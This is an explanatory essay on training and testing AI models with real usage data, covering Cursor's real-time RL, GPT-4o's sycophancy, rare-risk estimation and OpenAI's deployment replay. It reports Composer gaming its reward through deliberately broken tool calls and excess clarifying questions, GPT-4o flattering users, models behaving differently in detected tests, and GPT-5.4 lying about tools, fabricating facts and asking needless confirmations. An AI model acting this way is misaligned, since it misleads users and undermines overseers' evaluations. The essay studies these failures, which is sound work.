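Developers usually train coding agents in simulated copies of software projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A second model can play the user, but any mistakes that model makes about how people behave carry over into training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Cursor researcher also says that the model sometimes detects a fake environment and behaves differently there than in production.

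Cursor's alternative, which it calls real-time RL, uses real environments and real users. The company first tried it on Tab, its code-completion feature, and found it "highly effective" before applying it to Composer. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula, but part of it depends on the edits that Composer makes.
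3. Cursor updates the model's weights using these rewards.
4. It runs the new version on fixed tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day. This speed keeps the training data close to the model's current behavior. With older data, training could keep reinforcing a habit after it had stopped helping. Users' responses are noisy, so each update needs a large number of them.

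Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With real-time RL, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error. It didn't report results for the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from training on real use. The test covered only people using Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

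Cursor still uses synthetic tasks. During training for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor added synthetic ones to keep it improving. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and there is nothing to learn from comparing them. A representative sample of use will contain more and more such problems as the model gets better.

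### How Composer gamed its feedback

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two ways in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue a broken call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a negative reward. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores -1, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Trying scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ points on average, while a broken call scores 0. Every task came from a real user, but the filter let the agent remove its likely failures from the sample. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

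In the second, subtler exploit, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward before the rate collapsed.

Jackson and colleagues think real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a person who wanted working code will object. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That condition is difficult to meet, and using real situations doesn't guarantee it.

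GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. It originally optimized Copilot's suggestions for how often programmers accepted them, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, if programmers accept a five-character suggestion 60% of the time and a 60-character one 30% of the time, the short one has twice the acceptance rate but adds an average of only three characters each time it is shown, compared with 18 for the long one. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code.

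### Thumbs up for flattery

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

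OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

A simple example shows how a useful signal can do this. Someone tells the model about a reckless plan to quit their job. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal based on ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

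$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering answer scores higher when $w$ exceeds one third. Better sampling of prompts would not change this, because both scores are for answers to the same prompt. A developer could sample prompts in exactly the proportions of real use and still train the model to flatter this person.

The timing of feedback also matters. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People rate an answer shortly after reading it, which may be well before they learn whether the advice was good.

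OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. Its fixed tests covered mathematics, programming, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

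The trial with users was about as representative as a test before release can be, since real people brought their own questions. But it measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which was much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it could easily miss the same problems. The hand-picked expert testers came closer to noticing what was wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when trials with users go well. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

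### One conversation in a million

A sound reward can act only on situations that appear in the data. If a dangerous situation arises once in a million conversations, the chance that a random sample of $n$ conversations contains at least one instance is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n \approx 1-e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

If something occurs in one in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including it. A sample of a million contains one instance on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of getting at least one takes about three million conversations, and even then the developer can expect only about three examples, which is very little to train on.

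Finding no cases in the smaller sample of 100,000 conversations isn't very reassuring either, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, a one-in-a-million situation comes up about 1,000 times.

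The standard solution is to oversample the situations likely to matter, then reweight the results. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, ten of them dangerous, and can review only 100,000. A random sample will probably contain none of the ten. The company could use a crude filter that flags 20,000 conversations, including nine of the dangerous ones. It then reviews all 20,000, plus a random 80,000 of the remaining 9.98 million. Each flagged conversation counts once, and each of the others counts 124.75 times because it represents that many unflagged conversations.

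The company now finds at least nine cases for the same amount of work. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but in more than 99% of samples the tenth case doesn't appear and the estimate is nine. When it does appear, the estimate is about 134. Reweighting thus corrects for known biases in a filter, but a kind of danger that the filter misses remains nearly as hard to find as before.

For training, the company may not want to restore the natural proportions fully, because reweighting would then give a one-in-a-million situation only a millionth of the total weight, however many examples of it the company had found.

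A test can also include the right situation and still miss the failure, because language models choose words partly at random. The same request can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its single most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

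Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by oversampling bad answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the altered one, each occurrence counts as 0.001. In 500 attempts, the altered model gives that answer about 50 times, and $50 \times 0.001 / 500$ gives the original probability of 0.0001. The original model would probably never give it in 500 attempts. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. The coverage condition for reweighted training data also applies here, so the altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can.

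Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a small test. They estimate how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, then use the pattern among the ten riskiest requests to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They assumed both sets came from the same population, and a model had written the requests, so the forecasts may be less accurate for a changing population of real users.

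### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a model on real use before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Draw recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
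3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another model to count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared replaying these ordinary conversations with OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying the conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

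An even simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate than this forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its overall score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate on eight. The table shows three replay forecasts that were more accurate than the previous rate and three that weren't, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

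| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the arithmetic as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, but the researchers found that their method would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before looking at the results they were predicting.

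Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They calculated that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to copy because a replayed agent can't safely edit live files or send real messages. In a separate experiment on coding by OpenAI's employees, another model supplied the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a model trying to tell real from simulated work did no better than chance.

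Real conversations also largely lack the clues that had helped Claude recognize staged tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests.

The method is poor at detecting rare behavior. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but still recommend adversarial tests for the most serious dangers. The method also depends on testing for the right faults. Replaying conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o would have produced plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would have needed a test that counted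 flattery as a fault.

### What a snapshot of use misses

People find new uses for a model after its developer has sampled how they use it. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Training data sampled in proportion to use in early 2024 would have given little weight to those conversations, where flattery could do the most harm.

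Users also adapt to the model, so the tasks they bring to it partly depend on what the developer has already released. Suppose 100 people ask a model for help with spreadsheets in January and 60 get bad answers. If half of those 60 give up, only 70 people will ask in February. A developer who trains on February's conversations in their natural proportions will then give the model less practice with spreadsheets because it handled them badly in January. Cursor's rapid updates keep its data current, but someone who has stopped using Composer for a task no longer sends dissatisfied messages about it.

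People also use a model differently as it improves. Jackson and colleagues expect people to give better agents longer tasks and check on them only every few hours. Cursor will then get feedback less often, though each piece should be more informative because the user is judging a finished result. In a replayed conversation, the user's messages are fixed, so they reflect what people asked of the older model. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic to limit this error. They found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was deployed than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing system prompts during that time.

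Privacy rules remove other parts of the population. OpenAI's main study included only people who let the company use their data to improve models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests from other companies' software. These omissions probably remove much of the confidential and commercial work, and reweighting can't restore it.

Outside researchers have even less access because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. This makes WildChat useful for an independent check, but its conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and contain little of the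 work that agents now do with tools.

People who don't yet use a product leave no records, so usage data can't solve the reference-class problem for them. Constantin reports that in December 2026, OpenAI agreed to keep supplying models to Grok Build and said the deal would bring its Astra models to more developers and businesses. A developer can't learn from existing logs what those new users will ask for. It can interview them, run a small trial or write tasks based on their work, but it has to choose the people and tasks before there is any traffic to sample.
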